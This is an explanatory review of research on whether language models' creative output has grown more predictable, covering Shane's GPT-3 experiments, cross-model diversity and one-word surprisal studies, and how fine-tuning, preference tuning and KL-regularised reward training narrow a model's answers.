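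The two studies agree about the top scores but differ about the average, which depends heavily on which models and people take part. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4 scored above the human average, Gemini Pro matched it and other models fell below it. The human average also varies between groups. People in the older studies that Wenger and Kenett consulted scored higher on all three tests than Wenger and Kenett's own online participants, so a model could beat one group and only match another.

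A model can also score higher than people on average but have a smaller share of exceptional scores. Suppose people average 78 with a standard deviation of 6, and a model averages 82 with a standard deviation of 3. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 2.3% of the people score above 90, but only 0.4% of the model's lists do. People score above 90 about six times as often, despite their lower average, because their scores are more spread out.

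This matters to someone who wants one excellent idea and can ask as often as they like. Sun and colleagues pooled ten responses from one model with responses from groups of people and counted how many of the top-rated responses came from each. The model's ten responses contributed the same number as eight to ten people did. Beyond that, matching each additional person took two more responses from the model, which is expected if later responses increasingly repeat earlier ones. This count may overstate the models' contribution, since two responses with the same good idea can both be among the top-rated.

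## Were earlier models more surprising than current ones?

Some people who have worked with language models for years find current assistants less surprising than the models of 2020. The older text probably was more surprising to read, but some of the surprise came from mistakes, random sampling and careful selection of outputs. Since 2023, answers from different companies' models have become more similar, clearly on one creativity test and only slightly on everyday requests. The studies that track this change leave out the original GPT-3, so they can't directly test the comparison people make most often.

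### Socks, recipes and drawing prompts

Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, has blogged about the odd output of neural networks since 2016. The early networks ran on a laptop, and each learned only from a list she gave it. One network's attempt at a pickup line, "You look like a thing and I love you", became the title of her 2019 book. In the interview *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Scientific American asked her whether a current model's line would have the same charm. She said she expected "a depressing remix of Internet pickup lines".

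Shane made her most direct comparison on the blog AI Weirdness, using novelty socks. She wrote a list headed "List of 10 most unusual novelty sock patterns:" that described 14 socks she liked, and had several models continue it. Four of the models were different sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

| Model | One of its socks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada, the smallest (2020) | "Over a million memory sticks made from stars" |
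| GPT-3 Babbage (2020) | "Violins and Prawns" |
| GPT-3 Curie (2020) | "Grinning neutrinos with dirty fingers" |
| GPT-3 DaVinci, the largest (2020) | "Unicorn riding a rainbow" |
| Updated DaVinci (2022) | "Turtles with top hats" |
| ChatGPT (2022) | "Sloth soiree" with sloths in tuxedos |

ChatGPT kept returning to alliterative animals, even when Shane asked for something else. One of its lists was eleven hoofed animals, ten of them in party hats. Shane thinks this happens because these models predict internet text. On this explanation, a model asked for the most unusual socks predicts what an old web page about unusual socks would say, and a model that predicts such pages better will suggest more familiar socks.

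The first four models in the table all came out in 2020, and Shane found the largest one's socks full of "common trendy tropes". In this experiment, then, some of the surprise disappeared as the models became larger and more capable, before OpenAI had turned any of them into a chat assistant. But the table exaggerates the change, because Shane says she included predictable socks from the largest model to make a point, and that it also produced some "highly weird" ones.

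Shane has also published machine-written drawing prompts every October since 2019. The 2019 list, from GPT-2, included "Take Control of Ostrich". The 2020 list on AI Weirdness, from GPT-3, included "Yuri, Mayor of the Moon" and "A lowercase infinity". For *Botober 2022* (2022), Shane staged an interview with a newer version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The newer version worked well for the interview, but its list of prompts was "just too bland". She used the original GPT-3 for the list instead and got "Saucepan sloth" and "A pianist who has been turned into a tapir".

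A year later, in *Botober 2023* (2023), Shane complained that the chatbots of the day produced "generic, predictable text that doesn't vary much from trial to trial". *Botober 2024* (2024) and *Botober 2025* (2025) went back to very small networks. AI Weirdness (2026) reports that Shane first tried Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for the 2026 list. She gave up when it produced "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list, and trained a tiny network on 42,000 racehorse names instead.

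The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar comparison about fiction in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, asking why Branwen's GPT-3 samples from June 2020 "still read so well" when GPT-4 is far better at programming. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, also by Branwen, gives "GPT-3 davinci vs ChatGPT" as an example of AI values getting worse over time. Branwen blames post-training and points out that ChatGPT struggled even to write a poem that didn't rhyme.

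Branwen thinks the old stories were good, while Shane enjoys ideas that barely make sense, so later models could have improved by one standard and declined by the other. Both observers know the models well, but neither counted how often each model produced something surprising.

### Changes since 2023

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether models from different providers have become more alike. They used 68 models that came out between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model took the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and answered the 100 everyday queries from the Artificial Hivemind study, once each. The researchers sorted the release months into nine successive groups. Within each group, they measured the semantic distance between the answers of every pair of models from different providers. They then fitted a straight line:

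$$\bar{d}_{ij} = \alpha + \beta \, b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{ij}$ is the average distance between the answers of models $i$ and $j$, $b_{ij}$ is the pair's group number, from 1 to 9, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the pair's deviation from the line. The slope $\beta$ is the change in distance from one group to the next.

| Test | Distance in the first group | Distance in the last group | Slope per group |
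|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Everyday queries | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

The slopes amount to a fall of about 22% on the Alternate Uses Task and 4% on everyday queries over the eight steps from the first group to the last. Because some providers have many more models than others, Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per provider in each group. The slope was negative every time on both tests, so its direction doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. However, every repeat used the same prompts and the same single answers.

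The falling distance shows that models from different providers are becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues suggest that models are also becoming less creative, but two models can move closer together by both giving the same unusual answer. The study used one answer per prompt, so it can't show whether a single model repeats itself more than it used to. On the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding, so part of the larger fall on that task may come from models writing such lists in a similar way.

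Parikh's One-Word Census measures surprise more directly, as the surprisal of each model's answers relative to those of all the other models. Parikh followed six model lines, with 58 models in all. The table gives average surprisal in bits for some of them.

| Model line | Early release | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 |
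| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Largest 3.8 model: 1.20 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00, Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23, V4 Pro: 1.81 |

Four of the six lines became more conventional. GPT's score fell by 0.82 bits, so a typical answer from the newest model is about 1.8 times as probable, given what other models answer, as one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude also became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models. The fifth generation partly reversed this, but unevenly, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 1.76 and Fable 5.1 only 1.30. DeepSeek's scores showed no steady trend.

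Across all six lines, later releases had lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of −0.27 (p = 0.042). But this comparison mixes small and large models. Gemini's line, for example, begins with a Pro model and ends with smaller Flash models. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42), which is too weak to establish an overall trend. Leaving out Claude strengthens it to −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data and treats the result as exploratory.

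Where answers became more conventional, the change was largest in categories with a dominant favourite, such as oak for trees. In these categories, average surprisal fell from 1.04 bits for the oldest model in each line to 0.48 for the newest, which means the probability of a typical answer, based on other models' answers, rose from about 49% to 72%. In the categories with the most varied answers, the average fell less, from 2.90 bits to 2.51.

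Recent models make up much of the census, so an older model might look surprising only because recent models give its usual answers less often. To test this, Parikh rescored every model against equal numbers of models from three periods. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.986 between the two versions.

A change in default settings is harder to rule out. Many recent models reason before they answer unless the user turns reasoning off. For 25 models that allow both, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default. The 2.10 average is close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2.06, so some of the decline between releases may come from the added reasoning step rather than from narrower underlying preferences.

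The release date also matters less than the choice of model. The three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released on the same day ranged from 1.60 to 1.99 bits. DeepSeek V3.2 was the third most surprising model in the census, although it came out after the much more conventional V3-0324 and descends from the same base model. Users who want less predictable one-word answers can get them from some current models.

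### Base models and assistants

The census by Patel and colleagues starts in March 2023. Its oldest GPT model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is already an assistant, whereas Shane and Branwen compared assistants with a base model.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compare base models with assistants in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, though they don't include GPT-3. They gave each model the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had it write the opening paragraphs. The older group was six base models from 2023 (four sizes of LLaMA, one Falcon and one Mistral), and the newer group was six assistants from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They compared both groups with journalists' own paragraphs from 2023–24 and 2025.

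Gude and colleagues used a hand-built computer grammar of English to analyse every sentence. They then calculated the diversity of the constructions in each sentence and of the grammatical types of its words. A construction might be a trailing phrase such as "killing all on board". A word's type describes how it behaves in a sentence, for example as a verb that takes a noun as its object. They call the variety of word types "lexical" diversity, but it does not measure vocabulary, because "undermines" and "rejects" can count as the same type.

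| Writers | Variety of constructions | Variety of word types |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Highest | Middle |
| Base models from 2023 | Middle | Highest |
| Assistants from 2024 | Lowest | Lowest |

The journalists' writing barely changed between the two periods, so a change in news style can't explain the models' decline. The assistants wrote fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o used few quotations. Short sentences, of up to 15 tokens, made up only 1% to 4% of the assistants' text, compared with 35% to 39% of the base models' and about a third of the journalists'.

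Some of this difference comes from the prompts. The base models simply continued the text, while the assistants were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences. Those instructions alone would discourage fragments and asides. The base models' wide range of word types is not clearly a strength, because a perfect imitation of the journalists would have matched their variety, not exceeded it. The types that most distinguished the base models' text included pronouns such as "I", "you" and "we", which suggests these models wrote more like people talking.

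All the older models in this study are base models and all the newer ones are assistants, so the study also can't separate the effect of age from that of post-training. The results support the view that base models produce text that is more varied in form. They don't show that a base model built today would be less varied than one from 2023, or that any of these models would give more varied ideas if asked for the same paragraph fifty times.

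Shane's 2022 comparison was much smaller, but it gave the original GPT-3 and the tuned version the same conversation to continue. Only the tuned version's list was too bland to use. This was one reader's opinion of one exchange, and the two versions may have differed in more than their post-training.

Creativity tests provide little sign that early models had better ideas, on average, than current ones. In 2022, Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Alternate Uses Task and compared its answers with answers they had already collected from people. Experts rated the answers for originality, usefulness and surprise, and people did better overall. In 2025, Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta gave the same task to 14 newer models, and all of them scored above the human average. The two studies used different people and scoring, so the gap between their results is not a precise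 measure of progress.

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that creativity scores had risen over the previous 18 to 24 months, and GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies. Only 0.28% of the models' answers matched the top 10% of human answers. If models' answers were becoming more alike while their scores stayed level, a reader would find them duller only after seeing many of them.

### Mistakes, chance and selection

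The small models were often surprising because they failed at the task. When Shane asked the smallest GPT-3 for Halloween objects to draw, its first suggestions included "Omlette" and "Standing oo". With the sock list, she suspected that the model was no longer describing socks at all. The tiny network behind the 2025 list wrote a recipe for "One Banana Salad" that contained no bananas but did call for "1 cup mayonnaise, chopped". A model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer such accidents, though people disagree about whether they count as creative.

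Some unusual answers are valid, though. The most surprising model in the census was Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft that scored 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as "chrysanthemum" for a flower. Most of the other seven belonged to the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

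Surprise also comes from how a program draws each token. For *A.I.nktober*, the 2019 list on AI Weirdness, Shane trained GPT-2 on so few examples that it memorised them, so she raised the temperature to 1.2 and then 1.4 to push it away from copying. In 2023 she found that raising the temperature worked on GPT-4 too. At 1.2, it suggested "Aerodynamic Potato" and "Mail cannot bleed." before its replies broke down into strings such as "gaselocity scoct slices vold". GPT-4 could therefore still produce lines much like those of the early models, but it rarely did so at the default setting.

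Parikh reran the census at a requested temperature of 0 and scored the new answers against the other models' original ones. The results show how much of the surprise in the models' answers depends on chance.

| Model | Surprisal at temperature 1 | Surprisal at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 bits | 1.83 bits |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 bits | 2.03 bits |
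| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.99 bits |

The first four models were among the five most surprising in the original census, and each lost more than one bit of surprise when retested. WizardLM-2, which had been fifth, became the most conventional of all 105 models, so its surprise had come from chance. Phi-4 also became more conventional but stayed in first place, so its surprise had come partly from chance and partly from unusual favourites. Claude Opus 4.5 ignores the temperature setting, so its second score only confirms the first.

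These lightly tuned models are the closest in the census to the old base models, though not identical. If the comparison holds, much of GPT-3's surprise came from spreading probability over many answers, and less from giving strange answers the highest probability. A user who saw only its most probable answer would then have found it fairly conventional. GPT-3 would still have been useful to someone looking for ideas, because each new attempt could bring a different one.

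Finally, readers saw only the best of the early outputs. Shane estimates that she showed about a tenth of the socks from the smaller GPT-3 models, because most of the rest made little sense and some seemed offensive. She picked the 2020 drawing prompts by hand because many were "terrible for one reason or another". In 2022 she let herself delete a reply and try again. The discarded text could also be repetitive. One of the weaker lists from 2020 included "Not an imitation of a pile of logs" along with piles of logs, straw, sand, porridge oats, black pepper and rubbish.

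Showing only the best outputs favours erratic models, because a model whose outputs vary more in quality can produce more of the best ones even if its average is lower. The same can happen with people's scores on creativity tests. Someone who reads one random idea from each model might usually prefer the newer model's, but the older model would look better on a blog that publishes only the best tenth.

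Selection can't be the whole explanation, because Shane selected from the newer models' output as well. Her 2023 post includes 31 of the most interesting prompts that GPT-4 gave her using one method. She still thought they read as AI-generated, and they were less strange than the best output from older models. The older models' wider spread was an advantage for someone willing to discard nine ideas out of ten.

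Readers have changed too. In 2020, few people had seen a computer write a passable story. Millions have now read chatbot text every day for years, and text surprises people less once they know what to expect from its source. Shane thought the GPT-4 prompts might seem artificial to her "because I had to read through so many of them".

A fair test would show readers unselected answers from the original GPT-3 and from current assistants, in equal numbers, without saying which was which. It may be too late to run this test because OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-3, and Parikh points out that researchers can no longer measure retired models through commercial services. They could use saved answers instead, but people probably saved the ones they liked.

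## Why do trained assistants repeat themselves?

Researchers mostly blame post-training for the repetition, but they disagree about which stage matters most and about whether post-training creates favourite answers or only strengthens ones the base model already had. Researchers can test this by comparing one base model with the assistants developers have made from it. Comparing GPT-3 with a current assistant can't settle the question, because the two differ in age, size and training data as well as in tuning.

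### Random numbers, games and poems

This problem is usually called mode collapse, which means that a model puts most of its probability on one or a few answers although many others would be acceptable. According to Parikh, the pseudonymous writer Janus gave the earliest account of it in tuned models in *Mysteries of Mode Collapse* (2022). A year later, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback improved generalisation but made outputs significantly less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did, according to summaries by Parikh and by Mahapatra in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026). This finding made preference tuning the main suspected cause of mode collapse.

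West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants made from it, each in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own assistant. The other three came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe, one from each stage. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference tuning, and finally reinforcement learning.

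West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread. The assistants gave 7 much too often, as people also do, and by a standard statistical measure their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Meta's assistant gave 7 most of the time, while the Tülu model with only supervised fine-tuning came closest to an even spread among the assistants. The base models also gave 7 more than any other number, though by a smaller margin, so the tuning seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

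When the models gave ten numbers in one reply, all of them came closer to an even spread, and the three larger Tülu assistants came closer than their base model. The assistants did so partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 0 to 10 most often contain three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences. The assistants' sequences most often contained none, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 times. The larger Tülu assistants therefore look more random than their base model when judged by how often each number appears, but less random when judged by how often numbers repeat.

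Predictability is a disadvantage in games such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts had the models play it, and a simple version of hide and seek, against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the larger models.

| Model (70 billion parameters) | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
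|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, plus DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, plus reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's assistant | −50 | −38 |

The base model did best in both games at both sizes. In the Tülu series, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning both lowered performance. The larger model's performance in hide and seek fell by 45 points after supervised fine-tuning and by another 36 after preference tuning, while in rock paper scissors preference tuning caused the bigger drop. The assistants also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

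In the last test, the larger models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. On all four topics, the poem rated most original came from the base model, whose coffee poem ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" The poem rated most pleasant always came from an assistant. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and comparing only the top poems favours a model whose quality varies widely. Still, if raters like these supplied the training data, tuning would favour pleasant poems over original ones.

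### What reward training aims for

The mathematics of reward training shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong preference in the model. Developers usually start from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage, and train it to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it began. Let $\pi(y)$ be the trained model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

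$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models have the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Direct preference optimisation optimises the same objective using pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

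To find the best probabilities, one sets the derivative of $J$ with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero. The probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a constant $\mu$:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

Only the first two terms depend on the answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ and absorbing the constants into a scaling factor gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

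The objective is strictly concave, so no other solution is as good. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the scaling factor cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \, \exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model compares time to a river and to a thief equally often, and the river gets 0.2 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the river by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so an even split becomes 88% to 12%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 makes it 98% to 2%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that developers commonly use a $\beta$ of 0.001, at which a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. A perfectly trained model would then practically never give the lower-reward answer, even if it is almost as good.

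If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds don't change. This often happens in mathematics, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong one 0. A reference model that gives one correct solution nine times as often as another would still do so after ideal training, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, because the objective never raises the odds of a rare solution that is just as good as a common one, though here the imbalance comes from the reference model and training only preserves it.

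Reward training can also change which answer is most likely. In the nine-to-one example, the rarer answer becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by $\beta \ln 9$, which is 0.22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and only 0.002 when $\beta$ is 0.001. So when the penalty is weak, small quirks in the reward can outweigh the reference model's probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of switch in a small simulation. The formula predicted that the most likely answer would change at a $\beta$ of about 0.13, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

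The narrowing comes from the reward when the penalty is weak. The penalty itself keeps the model's variety close to the reference model's, despite what the paper's title suggests. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the two papers define collapse differently. The proof shows that any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but an answer with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ would never appear in practice.

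The formula describes perfect training, and a real model may end up less varied than it predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained systems often settle on a few solutions even when others would earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one reason, which is that a network may be unable to represent the ideal mix of all correct answers and no wrong ones, so training can only reach imperfect alternatives. Suppose one alternative is a varied set of answers that is right 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference model, and another is a single answer that is always right but has a divergence of 3. Their scores are $0.95 - 0.1\beta$ and $1 - 3\beta$, so the single answer scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.017. The paper presents this effect as a qualitative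 prediction and does not estimate its size.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback all made the trained side dominate the models' default answers, including on topics left out of training. With supervised fine-tuning, models chose that side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data.

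Dierking and colleagues also told the models explicitly which side to take. The models did this well at first, but further training or a weaker penalty made them worse at it. In most failures, the model also couldn't recognise which answer fitted the requested view. A little extra training on recognition restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. A narrow default alone therefore doesn't show that a model can't produce the alternatives. The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, so the experiment shows what these methods can do but not how far ordinary assistants have narrowed.

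### Do raters reward the familiar?

Reward training amplifies differences in reward, but this doesn't explain why a common metaphor would get a higher reward than a rare one of the same quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Raters with this tendency would score a familiar joke above a fresh one that is equally good. The paper also proposes a prompt to restore variety.

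Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of model responses with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by the probability a base model assigned to its text. A response one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating.

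To see what this does in training, let the reward be true quality plus a bonus for typicality of strength $\alpha$:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

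The step works because $\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$. When several answers have the same true quality, their last factor is the same, so training raises their reference probabilities to a power greater than one. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, so a split of 60% to 40% becomes 69% to 31%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the power is 4 and the split becomes 84% to 16%.

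The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates don't give the power for a real assistant, partly because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The more typical of two equally correct responses may also have been clearer or better organised, which would have given the raters good reason to prefer it.

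A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same weakness, because it did not hold quality constant. Across four collections of ratings, five base models gave the higher probability to the response that raters preferred in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one collection, so that result is not evidence about people. The poetry contests give some independent support, since readers recognised the base model's poems as original and still tended to rank them low. These results make a bias towards familiar text likely, though its size in creative writing is uncertain.

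Even a strong bias couldn't explain all the repetition. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the base model's most likely response would remain the most likely. The bias also enters through human preferences, but much of the repetition is already present after supervised fine-tuning.

### Habits already in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed two model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, through post-training. They sampled 50 responses to each of the 100 open-ended queries from the Artificial Hivemind study. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity among a model's responses was already above 0.7 for most queries. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The ranking of queries by response similarity also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

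A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of shared ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. The comparison by Fortier and colleagues also left out base models, because they don't reliably answer questions. The later training stages added little similarity by this measure, but the comparison can't show whether supervised fine-tuning created the similarity or exposed what was already in the base models.

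To find out, they trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still had a favourite metaphor for every topic except hope, where its answers varied more. The training taught it only a format, so the favourites presumably came from the base model.

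Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and asked the model for 100 new ones. If the added metaphor was already the most common, it made up 48% to 92% of the answers, but if it was the sixth most common, it made up only 1% to 12%. Unlikely food metaphors had no lasting effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river 48% of the time. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning can reveal and amplify repetition but not introduce it.

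Their follow-up contradicts the last part of this. Repeated examples can replace an established habit that single examples mostly fail to change. The model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the same example appeared five to seven times, which is still less than 1% of the training data. A stock phrase could appear many times in commercial datasets, which are far larger. Dierking and colleagues also changed models' defaults completely, even when the base model leaned the other way, though they used many consistent examples.

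A simpler experiment gives better evidence that base models already have these habits. Fortier and colleagues asked three base models, which have had no post-training, to complete the text "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is". Llama's completions varied widely, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, the completions became much more alike. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic with those words added.

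| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

The few words of introduction changed which kind of document the text resembled, without changing what the models had learned, and a cheerful assistant's reply tends to contain a familiar metaphor. Showing the base models three well-known metaphors also made their answers more alike. Replacing these with metaphors about nature moved the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. So a base model has a different distribution of answers for each context, and some are much narrower than others. Post-training may produce repetition largely by always keeping the model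 in the assistant's context.

Mahapatra proposes a similar explanation for the style of assistants. The training text includes every kind of document, but users mostly ask for explanations, so the output overuses headings and lists.

The origin of the base model's narrow "assistant" distribution is less clear. Recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of chatbot output, which Fortier and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. Some of the habits may therefore come from earlier assistants rather than from human writing. In a preliminary analysis, the frequency of metaphors in the pretraining text was not enough to predict which one would dominate.

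### The census at each stage of training

Parikh's One-Word Census includes the base models that Fortier and colleagues had to leave out of their comparison of stages. Parikh gave each of the 96 prompts 20 times to models from each stage of three open training series. The table shows the average entropy, in bits, of each model's answers and the percentage of its answers that match the most common answer among the census's 105 models.

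| Series | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 (23%) | 1.35 (54%) | 1.15 (58%) | 1.09 (57%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 (25%) | 1.87 (37%) | 1.49 (43%) | 1.43 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 (5%) | 2.93 (22%) | 2.88 (19%) | 3.00 (18%) |

Supervised fine-tuning changed entropy the most in every series. It accounted for almost nine tenths of the total fall in entropy for the larger Olmo model and nearly three quarters for the smaller one. In Tülu, the later stages hardly changed entropy.

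Part of the change in the first step comes from the model learning to answer the question, so Parikh also looked directly at the probabilities of about six leading answers in each category. The base models already gave the highest probability to the census's favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise this percentage of categories, but in the larger Olmo model it raised the favourite's share of the six answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%. This supports the view that supervised fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing preferences.

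The word "serendipity" is an exception. When Parikh asked the larger Olmo base model to pick a word 199 times, it never picked "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, this was the most common answer at 14%. Its share fell to 7% after preference tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of these show a made-up tool that supplies random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples, so this is only a correlation. It suggests that a few relevant examples can create a favourite word that the base model didn't show, and that later training stages can weaken the preference.

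Models that share a base model can differ widely in how much they repeat themselves, depending on their post-training. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, which has the same base model, did so in only seven. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. DeepSeek continued V3.2's training before applying a new reinforcement learning recipe, so no single change explains the difference.

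Reasoning also makes answers more conventional, even though the extra random draws in a thinking trace could add variety. In Parikh's comparison of 25 models with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered surprisal enough to make a typical answer about 1.5 times as probable, given other models' answers. The text before the answer matters here too, as "Sure! Happy to help." did for the base models. Parikh did not test why reasoning has this effect. Models may use the trace to work through the options and settle on the safest, or they may have learned during reinforcement learning to use reasoning to find one correct answer.

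### Disagreements that depend on the measure

Some of the studies seem to attribute the narrowing to different stages because they start from different baselines. As later papers describe it, Kirk and colleagues' result compares reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning, so it would not count any earlier narrowing. The census starts from the base model and finds the largest change earlier in training, which is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' result. Parikh notes that Liu, using a different measure, traced repetition within a model to preference tuning.

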